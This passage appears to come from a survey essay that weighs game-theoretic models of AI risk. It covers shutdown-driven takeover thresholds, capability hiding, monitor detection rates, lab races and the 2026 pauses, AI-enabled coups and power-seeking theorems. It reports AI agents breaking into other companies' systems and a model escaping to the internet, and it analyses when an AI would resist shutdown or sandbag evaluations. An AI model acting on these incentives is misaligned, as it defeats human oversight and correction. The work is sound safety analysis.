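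Economists could estimate part of this dependence beforehand by calculating how much AI systems would produce without human help. Researchers could offer AI models enforceable deals and record whether the models keep them when they would gain more by cheating. If systems with secure rights and profitable trade still used force against people who posed no threat to them, the case for negotiated coexistence would be much weaker.

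### When seizing control pays

Unlike the models above, the one in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) gives an exact threshold for how large a threat of shutdown would make an AI system rebel. The players are one AI system and one human authority. The system earns a reward of 1 in every period it keeps running. While it cooperates, the authority shuts it down permanently with probability p in each period. The system can instead take over, which always succeeds, subtracts C from its reward once, and ends the risk of shutdown.

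If the system multiplies rewards by δ for every period of waiting, cooperation is worth 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)), and taking over is worth δ/(1 − δ) − C. Taking over therefore pays if C is below

C* = δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − p)).

With δ = 0.99 and p = 0.01, this is 99 − 50.25 = 48.75, so the system would give up almost 49 periods' worth of reward to avoid a 1% risk of shutdown. With δ = 0.9 and p = 0.1, it would give up only 3.74.

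Saklakov then lets the humans choose between trusting the system and shutting it down first. He concludes that no stable peace is possible if both sides know that the system would lose nothing by taking over, but that peace can be an equilibrium if taking over would leave it worse off. When the system would neither gain nor lose, his conclusion is stricter than the usual definition of an equilibrium, which requires only that nobody gains by switching.

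The assumption that takeovers always succeed matters a great deal. Suppose instead that an attempt may fail, that failure means permanent shutdown, and that trying has no other downside. With δ = 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown per period, the system needs a 51% chance of success before trying makes sense. If the risk is 10% per period, a chance of just over 9% is enough, because a system that expects humans to replace it soon has much less to lose.

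If p is zero, C* is −1, and the system won't take over even if doing so is free and certain to work. So in this model humans could avoid the conflict by promising never to shut the system down, provided it believed them. Saklakov doesn't include that option, and it would require humans to give up their main means of correcting a mistake. The promise works only because a takeover brings no extra reward in the model. If controlling more resources doubled the reward, a system with δ = 0.99 would get 198 from taking over and 100 from cooperating with no risk of shutdown.

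Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, also think trying to keep permanent control of AI systems could provoke a conflict. They propose reducing control gradually as the systems mature, and negotiating with them. In Powell's terms, each reduction would shift power, so its size would matter.

The risk of shutdown is the easiest quantity in Saklakov's threshold to estimate, because developers' policies and past decisions are evidence of it. Experiments in which AI models choose between earlier and later rewards could give a rough value for δ. Nobody can measure C, the cost of a takeover, beforehand. Saklakov represents an aligned system by making C so large that taking over is never worthwhile, so aligned systems don't rebel by construction. A theorist could then explain any outcome by assuming that C was high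 if there was peace and low if there was an attack.

He also argues that checking a system's incentive may require more computation than anyone could perform. This is a problem for his result about peace, which requires both sides to know that incentive. The direction of the effect is easier to test. All else equal, AI systems should resist more when experimenters raise the stated chance of shutdown. If they didn't, his model would describe those systems poorly. Whether trained systems want to stay in operation at all is a separate question.

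### When humans have nothing left to offer

A peaceful bargain can still leave humans worse off than they were before AI. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, asks when both sides would gain from the relationship. In most of the paper, the human and AI populations each act as a single party, and they divide one unit of resources between them.

The first threshold concerns AI systems that don't care about humans. Let θ be the fraction of their output they could keep without human help. Let h be the share of resources humans need to be as well off as before AI, and m the share that keeps human workers and infrastructure going. A division that benefits both sides exists if and only if

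θ < 1 − (the larger of h and m).

For example, suppose AI makes resources five times as productive when humans use them. In Mohseni's formula, humans then need one fifth of all resources to be as well off as before. If m is less than one fifth, a deal can benefit both sides as long as AI systems would lose more than 20% of their output without humans. This 20% threshold doesn't depend directly on how capable the systems are.

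Humans and AI systems may not reach a deal that benefits both, even if one exists. AI systems with nearly all the bargaining power would pay humans only enough to keep them working, or only as much as humans could get if talks failed. Competition between AI systems raises the human share, but not above the value of what humans contribute.

Humans can still threaten AI systems that have become fully independent. In the example, without the systems' goodwill, humans keep their old standard of living only if they could destroy more than 20% of what the systems can produce. This gets harder as AI improves. If humans could destroy 30% and the systems then became ten times as productive, the same damage would amount to 3%.

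Humans without either kind of leverage depend on the AI systems caring about them. Mohseni assumes the AI systems put a weight α on human welfare and 1 − α on their own goal. If they have all the bargaining power, α must exceed K/(K + u), where K is their output per unit of resources and u is the rate at which human welfare rises with resources at the share h. In the example, u is about 1.84, so the required weight is 0.35 when K is 1, 0.84 when K is 10 and 0.98 when K is 100.

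These numbers depend on the units chosen for the two kinds of welfare, and the rise towards 1 depends on the goals being insatiable. If AI also raised the productivity of resources held by humans, keeping it equal to K, the required weight would stay at 0.73 however capable the systems became.

Mohseni's conclusion conflicts less with Salib and Goldstein's than it appears to, because they set aside the most capable systems, which, in the words Mohseni quotes, "may simply not need anything from humans". Legal rights might prevent conflict while θ is low enough, but the two views differ on what to expect afterwards. Mohseni argues that laws will still bind after that only if something enforces them, either an AI system that cares about humans or a constraint built into the AI systems themselves.

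Matthew Barnett has argued that AI systems that no longer need humans also have less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees that humans lose nothing if such systems can get what they want without taking anything humans have. The relationship would no longer count as mutualism, though, because the AI systems wouldn't benefit from it. So people could still live well after mutualism ends, and predicting harm requires the further claim that AI systems would compete with humans for land, energy or materials.

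Mohseni assumes that AI systems become less dependent on humans as they become more capable. There are precedents, such as the steep fall in the number of American horses and mules after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them, but new kinds of human work might keep appearing. This assumption is the easiest part of the argument to check, because researchers can track how much of the work of making chips, generating power and running data centres still requires people. If AI capabilities grew for many years while that share hardly changed, the assumption would look wrong. The weight α is much harder to measure, because Mohseni defines preferences by what systems reliably do, and nobody has seen what AI systems do once they no longer need humans.

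Suppose humans would halt any AI system they knew to be highly capable. If such systems aren't too common and lose little enough by hiding their ability, all of them will hide it, including aligned ones that value continuing to operate. Hidden ability would then be no evidence of misalignment, because aligned and misaligned systems would be equally likely to hide it. Evaluators could test this prediction by telling some models that a high score will lead to a halt and others that it won't. If well-aligned models scored equally well in both groups, the prediction wouldn't hold for them.

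### Whether humanity and AI are single players

Humanity is not literally a single player, since governments and companies already disagree about AI. Treating it as one could still be a harmless simplification. A modeler can test this by splitting the player and checking whether the prediction changes, as it does in Powell's model of domestic politics.

Suppose a country would win a war with probability 0.7 and fighting would destroy a fifth of the prize. If the country were united, both it and its opponent would accept any peaceful division that gave the country between 0.56 and 0.76 of the prize. But the country has two factions, and whichever is in power keeps 80% of the country's share and leaves the other 20%. The ruling faction has a 50% chance of staying in power if it makes peace and a 90% chance if it fights and wins.

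Even the best peaceful deal, 0.76, gives the ruling faction an average of 0.76 × 0.5 = 0.38. War gives it 0.56 × 0.74 = 0.41, because it expects to keep 74% of whatever the country wins. The faction therefore chooses war, although the country as a whole would prefer peace. A government that expected to lose office for making concessions to AI systems could have the same incentive. Researchers could test for this before any conflict by checking whether leaders who compromise over AI lose support.

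Mohseni's result also changes if humanity is divided into groups. If AI systems can buy what they need from several identical groups of people, those groups undercut each other until each is no better off than it would have been without a deal. No group then has much bargaining power, even if the AI systems depend heavily on humans. People can already observe whether suppliers of chips, electricity and labour act together or compete.

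Goldstein thinks the structure of the game matters more than the structure of the AI side, and that his analysis applies whether that side is one powerful system, a swarm of copies or a loose alliance. He also describes how separate systems might come to act together: they could begin with strikes, then pool money for research that benefits them all, and later set up their own police. Each step would be visible. If AI systems instead kept competing for human customers and reporting each other's misconduct, modeling them as one opponent would be a mistake.

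Saklakov conjectures that a single system with an incentive to take over could drag the others into a conflict, but doesn't prove it. Mohseni has a more precise result about populations that mix aligned and misaligned systems. Suppose aligned systems leave 20% of their resources to humans, misaligned ones leave nothing, and systems multiply in proportion to what they keep. Monitors that confiscate half the resources of each misaligned system they catch must then catch more than 40% of the misaligned systems to stop them from spreading.

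If the monitors are AI systems from the same population, their detection rate falls as misalignment spreads. Suppose they catch 80% of misaligned systems when almost all systems are aligned. Misaligned systems then die out if they start below half of the population and take over if they start above half. Developers could estimate the detection rate before any conflict by secretly planting systems known to be misaligned and counting how many the monitors find.

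## Predictions about races and the concentration of power among people

People could use AI to take power from each other, or lose control of AI while competing, even if the systems had no plans of their own. One prediction is that companies and states racing to build powerful AI will cut back on safety. Another is that whoever has the best systems will no longer need anyone else's cooperation. These predictions should be easier to test than predictions about superintelligence, because the companies and states already exist.

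### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so the chance of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level.

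A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number μ represents how much skill matters compared with cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth se more to it than a rival winning. But lowering safety also makes its project less likely to succeed if it would have won anyway, which has a 1/n chance against n − 1 equal rivals. The gain and the loss balance when se/μ = 1/n, so every team chooses s = μ/(en), or full safety if this is above 1.

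If the teams know each other's capabilities, the most capable team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up, Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below s − Δ. Winning would then be worth less than s − Δ to the runner-up, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70%.

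The table shows the chance of disaster when μ is 2, calculated from their formulas.

| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Less enmity between teams always lowers the risk of disaster. More teams usually raise it, but if μ is 10, enmity (e) is 1 and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%. This happens because only weak teams cut corners on safety in that case, and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

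Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their own and their rivals' capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close, because being careful could lose it the race.

Nobody can measure μ or e for real companies, so we can't use the model to calculate the actual risk. Its predictions about changes are more useful. For example, it predicts that a lab will become less careful when a close rival appears, and more careful when it pulls ahead.

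### When rivals can see each other stop

The teams in that model choose once and can't react to each other. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), each of two firms develops a technology until it decides to stop for good. Further development makes a firm more profitable but risks a disaster that ends both firms' profits.

Suppose another month of development would raise a firm's future profits by 2%. If its rival had stopped developing, the firm would continue if that month carried a 1% risk of disaster but stop if the risk were 3%. Fudenberg and Koh prove that if each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past the point where the risk outweighs this gain. Past that point, each wants to stop as long as the other does too.

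If firms are too slow to detect that a rival has stopped, racing forever can become an equilibrium, and disaster is then certain. If each firm thinks the other is fairly likely to be a fanatic who will never stop, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With somewhat more trust, stopping at once and racing until disaster are both equilibria. Faster detection can backfire in this case, because a firm loses less by waiting for the other to stop first.

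Armstrong and colleagues found that information is dangerous, while here it mostly helps, because the firms learn different things. Knowing a rival's strength before making a single choice can encourage a firm to gamble, whereas seeing a rival stop makes it safer to stop too. Race theory therefore has no general prediction about transparency, and a test of it has to specify who learns what and when.

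*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can pause and resume AI development while safety research advances at its own steady speed. There is no risk while AI capabilities stay at or below the level that safety research can handle. Suppose racing together raises both firms' profits by 10% a year, and keeping pace with safety research raises them by 5%. Both firms are then better off keeping pace if racing carries a constant risk of disaster above 5% a year. They may still race, because a firm that speeds up alone also takes profits from its rival.

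In a game-theoretic model of competing AI firms, racing is the only equilibrium when the risk is low enough. At intermediate levels of risk, the firms might race or keep pace, and at high levels racing is no longer an equilibrium. Impatience, slow safety progress and a delay before rivals can see a firm's internal capabilities all favour racing. The intermediate case fits almost any behaviour, so the theory rules out much more if someone estimates the risk before seeing what the firms do.

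### How much slower a common rule would be

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) quantifies the difference between racing and coordination. In its model, three labs each choose how much of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

In Gan's main scenario, a racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083. When the remaining hazard is small, this is roughly an eight-percentage-point cut in the chance of catastrophe. Impatience accounts for 0.0025 of this threshold, each lab's counting only a third of the danger it creates accounts for 0.005, and the contest for the prize accounts for the remaining 0.075. A rule that applied equally to all three labs would eliminate the last two parts,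 leaving a threshold of 0.0025.

The racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, take 18 months to get from automated coding to AI that surpasses top human experts, and face a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under the common rule, the same progress takes 69 months and the chance of catastrophe falls to 6%.

Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, and chooses the strength of the contest so that labs spend half their computing power on research. The calculation therefore shows how strong the contest would have to be to produce that behaviour, not that real labs are racing this hard. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points rather than 69.

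In the main version of Gan's model, labs devote more of their computing power to capability research as their number grows: 11% with two labs, 50% with three, and 95%, the maximum allowed, with four. This version assumes that adding labs doesn't change the industry's total hazard if the share devoted to research stays the same. If each new lab adds its own hazard instead, labs may devote less to research as their number grows, although total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates.

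### A race in the laboratory

Experiments with people can test some of these predictions. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) builds on a line of models, including *To regulate or not* (2019), in which careless developers move faster but run a personal risk of disaster.

Participants played in pairs. In each round, a player who chose Safe moved forward one step, and a player who chose Unsafe moved 1.5 steps and earned more immediately. Each Unsafe choice also increased the player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round after that had a 20% chance of being the last.

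Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, and their results supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected players' attitudes to risk to predict their choices.

They then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that players responded to their rivals, with the odds of choosing Unsafe nearly twice as high if the rival had just done so. The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the title suggests. The effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). Among players who had themselves chosen Unsafe in the previous round, falling behind seemed to have the opposite effect.

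The response to rivals fits models in which each side's restraint depends on the other's. But everyone in the experiment was competing, so the results can't show whether competition itself makes people less careful without a comparison group that had no rival. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the disaster in Armstrong's model hurts all the teams.

### What the labs did in 2026

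Events in 2026 offer a rough test outside the laboratory. In January, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that this would be better for the world, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A race model would predict this, since a developer gives up more by pausing when rivals are close behind.

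Then AI agents from Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other companies' systems, and both companies paused some training between July and September. In September, Amodei called for the industry to slow down so safety research could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Elon Musk expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for it.

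OpenAI also stopped training its most capable models after one of them got limited access to the internet. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company used teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its restricted systems, fixed the problems they found, and resumed training on 1 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found further weaknesses in a pilot review. OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes.

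On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable, and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos attended the meeting with Trump but didn't sign. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord doesn't give companies a common auditor or testing method.

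The signatories met officials again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), they agreed to have an internal team and an outside auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and said they would aim for a board committee to review compliance by the same date. None of these milestones limits how fast anyone develops AI.

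People can read these events in at least three ways.

| Reading | What its supporters should have predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Racing is the best choice whatever rivals do | No lab gives up time while its rivals continue | Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some training |
| The break-ins changed the payoffs | Pauses follow incidents and end after repairs, whether or not rivals slow down | OpenAI's September pause fits closely |
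| Each lab will slow down if the others do | Labs slow down together, look for ways to check on each other, and speed up if others don't follow | Leaders endorsed slowing down together, but the accord set no limit on speed |

The pauses refute the claim that no lab will ever stop voluntarily while rivals keep going, but they don't refute the race models above. Teams in Armstrong's model sometimes choose full safety. In Gan's main scenario, each month's head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so an 11-day delay lowers those odds by less than 3%. A lab racing as hard as it could might easily accept that to avoid lawsuits or another break-in. A year-long pause would be a much better test, since it would multiply a rival's odds by about 2.5.

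The explanation that payoffs changed fits the September pause best, but it is also the easiest to invent afterwards. To rule that out, someone would have needed to predict in writing in June that a lab whose agents escaped would stop training until it had fixed the problem. People could still test that prediction on the next incident. If a lab had a similar failure but kept training because a rival was catching up, the explanation would look weaker.

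The January remarks are valuable to supporters of the third reading because they came before the pauses. But Hassabis and Amodei would probably have said the same in a prisoner's dilemma, where both sides also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. The two games differ in what a lab does once its rivals have stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it speeds up to win the race, whereas in the third reading it stops as well. No lab has faced that choice, because no rival has stopped in a way that others could verify. OpenAI's explanation for resuming training was about security, not about what other labs were doing.

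Gan predicts that the accord won't slow the race, because each lab still gains just as much by going faster. The model also predicts that if audits made every lab devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs would raise the share for capability research from 50% to 75% and serve fewer customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 54%. Labs could help test this by publishing how they divide their computing power before and after the audits begin.

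### Races and war between states

States might race for different reasons than companies do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. It also predicts that a race would leave less time for alignment research and make it harder for the United States and China to cooperate on it. No authority above the two states can stop them from cutting corners, as a government can with its own companies.

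*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the payoffs in the usual case for racing, which treats the situation as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing increases several risks, that people may overestimate the benefits of winning, and that racing makes rivals more likely to race too. The last claim is partly testable. The argument against racing would be stronger if Chinese spending on advanced AI rose after American projects sped up. If that spending instead followed Chinese plans and budgets whatever the United States did, American restraint would achieve little.

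A race could also lead to war. A state that expects to become permanently weaker has a reason to attack while it still can, which is the commitment problem in Powell's model. But a nuclear war would be enormously destructive, so AI would have to shift the balance of power very far to make one worthwhile. Sabotaging a data centre would do much less damage. On this reasoning, sabotage should come well before open war. If one side pulls clearly ahead and sabotage still never happens, people who expect war over AI should be less confident.

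Some researchers think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Fudenberg and Koh mention proposals by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and by the AI Futures Project, in which the United States and China would hold each other back by threatening to disable or destroy data centres. Such a threat works only if each state can see the other's progress in time and still reach its data centres. If a state can hide its progress or protect its data centres, its rival may strike early instead. The same threat could therefore lead to restraint or attack, depending on which of these conditions hold.

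### Ruling without soldiers, officials or workers

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, because fewer competitors usually means less pressure to skimp on safety. A single project might be safer in that respect, but fewer people would control the technology.

People who worry that someone will use AI to seize power start from the fact that rulers need soldiers to follow orders, officials to carry out policies, and workers to produce things they can tax, and any of these groups can refuse. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to take over the Soviet government, but members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within days. If the hardliners had controlled obedient AI systems that could do the soldiers' work, they would not have needed the unit's cooperation.

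Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They are most worried about three changes. Leaders could replace people with AI systems that are loyal only to them. Someone with access to training could give AI systems secret loyalties that would persist after a government or army adopted the systems. A few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves and use them to plan a coup, invent weapons or carry out cyberattacks that nobody else could match.

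Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* describes a broader danger than outright seizures of power. It also considers economies in which a few people own most of the productive assets, and damage to everyone else's ability to understand what is happening and organise against it. These could reinforce each other. A company that earned most of a country's income could more easily influence what people read, and confused citizens would be less able to stop a president from taking emergency powers.

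One objection is that almost everyone would lose from such a seizure, including most of the rich and powerful. Generals, judges, rival executives and members of parliament already have a lot to protect, so we would expect them to resist while they still can.

Members of this elite might resist a seizure of power, but a shared interest in resisting doesn't guarantee that they will. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a member gets 3 from openly resisting a seizure that fails and −10 from resisting one that succeeds. Staying quiet is worth 2 if the seizure fails and 0 if it succeeds. If the probability of failure is p, and we ignore this one person's effect on it, resisting is worth 3p − 10(1 − p) and staying quiet is worth 2p. Resisting is better only if p is above 10/11, about 91%. Members will therefore all resist if they expect each other to, but if they expect silence, they will all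 stay quiet and the seizure will succeed.

AI could make the second outcome more likely by helping the plotters identify and watch their opponents. The plotters might also proceed in small steps, so that no single step seems worth the risk of opposing. But opponents with their own AI systems could discover a plot sooner and find each other more easily. That is why Davidson and his co-authors care so much about who has access to the best systems.

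The theory is easier to test than the objection and reply suggest, because it requires two changes that outsiders could observe. AI systems would have to take over jobs in which people can now refuse orders, and they would have to obey illegal orders or have secret loyalties. Auditors could check the second condition by asking systems to help with realistic simulated coups, and the hidden-goal tests described earlier would also work for secret loyalties.

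The absence of an AI-enabled coup so far is weak evidence against the theory, since no army has replaced most of its soldiers with AI. If several armies and governments replaced most of their personnel with AI and their leaders still found it just as hard to get illegal orders carried out, that would be strong evidence against the theory. Progress on making AI obey its operators would reduce the risk of misaligned takeover but could make a coup easier, unless developers also trained systems to refuse to help overthrow a government.

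### Measuring who is ahead

One measure of concentration among AI developers is the capabilities index from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress, which combines many benchmarks. In November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead with a score of 154, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 at 151. If the lead keeps changing hands, that counts against the prediction that one developer will soon pull away from the rest. But a public index can't include models that companies haven't released, which matter most for a secret seizure of power.

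Epoch also estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were about three months behind the best models on average. A short lag makes exclusive access harder to maintain, but how much three months matters depends on the speed of progress. Gan assumes an 18-month path to AI that surpasses top experts, with half of the progress coming in the last three months. On that path, open-weight models with the same lag would be only halfway there when the leading model surpassed top experts.

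Computing power is more concentrated by country than by company. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), Konstantin Pilz and colleagues estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in their sample in March 2025, and China 15%. Companies owned 80%, up from 40% in 2019. The sample covered only an estimated 10–20% of the world's total, so these shares are rough.

None of this directly measures political power. A company with 90% of the market still has to obey courts and pay taxes, and the government can break it up, as the US Supreme Court did with Standard Oil in 1911. A president or general with no market share at all could order several competing companies to supply the systems for a coup. Five equally strong developers would then look like healthy competition even though they all served the same person.

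Market measures are still useful because seizing power is easier if nobody else has comparable AI. A more direct measure of concentration would be how many people have to cooperate before someone can use the most powerful systems against political opponents, and how many of those people could refuse without being replaced. Researchers could learn some of this from companies' access rules, military chains of command and emergency laws. If the number of people who have to cooperate fell from thousands to a dozen, power would have become much more concentrated, even if market shares hadn't changed.

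## Whether power-seeking theorems predict what trained systems do

Unlike a coup in which AI systems only have to follow a general's orders, a misaligned takeover requires systems that seek power for their own purposes. The main reason to expect such systems is instrumental convergence, the idea that the same means are useful for very different goals. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2008. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post by the researcher Alexander Turner, illustrates it with one system that wants paperclips, another that wants blue pixels on a webcam and a third that wants people to look happy. All three would benefit from more computing power and would do worse if people shut them down or changed their goals.

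*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) paired this idea with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If so, a system won't become kind just by becoming more intelligent. Bostrom also concluded that many intelligent agents will probably pursue certain means because those means help with so many goals. Most of the later dispute is about this inference.

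### Carlsmith's six premises

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) turned the idea into an argument about what will happen by 2070. It concerns AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what gaining power would do for them, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. Each premise assumes the earlier ones are true.

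| Premise | Kind of claim | What people can check today |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | Empirical | How well existing systems plan, and how they compare with experts |
| 2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | Empirical | What companies spend on AI agents and what customers pay for |
| 3. Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | Empirical, with partly conceptual support | Whether developers can remove unwanted behaviour, and whether it stays away in new situations |
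| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause over $1 trillion of damage | Empirical | Smaller attempts to gain power |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | Empirical | Very little, because the direct test is the catastrophe |
| 6. That loss destroys humanity's long-term potential | Mostly conceptual and moral | Nothing, because it depends on what makes a future good |

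If each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all of them are true would be 26%. Carlsmith put this chance at about 5% in 2021 and raised it to more than 10% a year later, calling his estimate highly unstable.

Carlsmith uses instrumental convergence to link misbehaviour that comes from a system's goals to power-seeking in particular. A system can misbehave in this way without seeking power. In his example, an AI system runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but in certain storms it supplies only one. That is harmful, but the system isn't seeking power. It would be if it hacked into other computers to plan the supply better, or stopped engineers from removing it.

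Carlsmith writes that power is useful for achieving objectives "almost by definition", but he calls instrumental convergence an empirical claim. It predicts that a system will seek power if it is planning towards a bad goal and can recognise that power would help. Carlsmith admits that training might produce systems that never consider such plans, much as most people rarely consider murder. He doubts this would be easy, because the system would have to keep ignoring something useful that it could notice.

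Critics point out that most people don't spend their lives pursuing power. Carlsmith replies that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque but won't try to start a billion-dollar company, because the chance of success is too low. On this view, how much power an agent seeks depends on its abilities and opportunities as well as its goals.

### What the theorem proves

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to give the argument a mathematical basis. Their result is easiest to see in a small decision tree.

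A system first goes left or right. Going left lets it reach any one of three end states, A, B or C. Going right leads only to D, which is shutdown. The system stays in its end state forever and cares only about which one it reaches. If we know nothing about its preferences, each end state is equally likely to be its favourite, so going left is best three times in four, even if the system has no special aversion to shutdown. With 99 end states on the left, going left would be best 99% of the time.

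"Power" in the theorem means how well a system could do from a given position, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose the value of each end state is a random number between 0 and 1. After going right, the system gets the value of D, which averages 1/2. After going left, it gets the best of three values, which averages 3/4. Going left therefore seeks more power. (The match between this 3/4 and the chance that left is best depends on how the values are drawn, and the two numbers usually differ.)

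The general definition is

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

Here s is the system's current state, R(s) is the reward for being there, and V* is the most reward the system could collect from then on. The weight γ sets how much future reward counts. Turner and colleagues subtract R(s) because the system can't control where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

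"Tend" also has a special meaning. The theorem counts the ways of assigning values to end states and doesn't require preferences to be random. Any four values, such as 10, 5, 2 and 0, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways, and 18 of these put the 10 on the left. The proof shows that whenever an assignment makes going right best, swapping the values of A and D produces one that makes going left best, so the assignments that favour right can never outnumber those that favour left. Turner and colleagues compare this to a vote in which every assignment counts equally, but acknowledge in a footnote that some assignments may be more likely in practice.

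The same reasoning applies to many larger environments. In Pac-Man, if a ghost catches the player, the game ends on a single screen, while staying alive keeps thousands of other possibilities open. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour staying alive, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score.

Seeking power isn't always optimal, though. In one of the paper's examples, a route with a power of 0.75 is optimal for only a third of random goals. A route with a power of 0.67 is optimal for the other two thirds, for which the more powerful route is a detour. Whether seeking power is optimal also depends on the environment. For example, driving to the airport is a good start for most long journeys, but not for someone whose private jet can take off from anywhere.

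Turner and colleagues also assume a finite number of states and a system that can see everything relevant and always acts optimally. They write that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power.

### Turner's later doubts

In May 2023 Turner added a warning to his post about the theorem. He still considered its narrow technical claims correct, but called the post "practically irrelevant to alignment" because it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward does in training.

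The theorem counts reward functions, the rules that assign a reward to each state, and assumes that a system pursues whatever its reward function rewards. But developers use reward to adjust a system so that it becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned reward. The resulting system may not pursue reward itself. A child who gets sweets for practising the piano may grow up to love music, or sweets, or neither. In a later version of the paper, Turner and colleagues acknowledge assuming that reward functions describe a trained system's goals reasonably well. They think this is roughly true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but not of every system.

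*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that systems act optimally. It requires only that a system be retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. For example, in the tree, a system that picks its favourite end state 80% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the four at random, still goes left three times in four.

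This answers the objection that real systems make mistakes. But it still counts possible settings, whereas developers don't choose a system's settings by lottery.

### Thorstad's case against the inference

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help with a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue it.
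- They would be likely to pursue so much of it that success would permanently disempower humanity.

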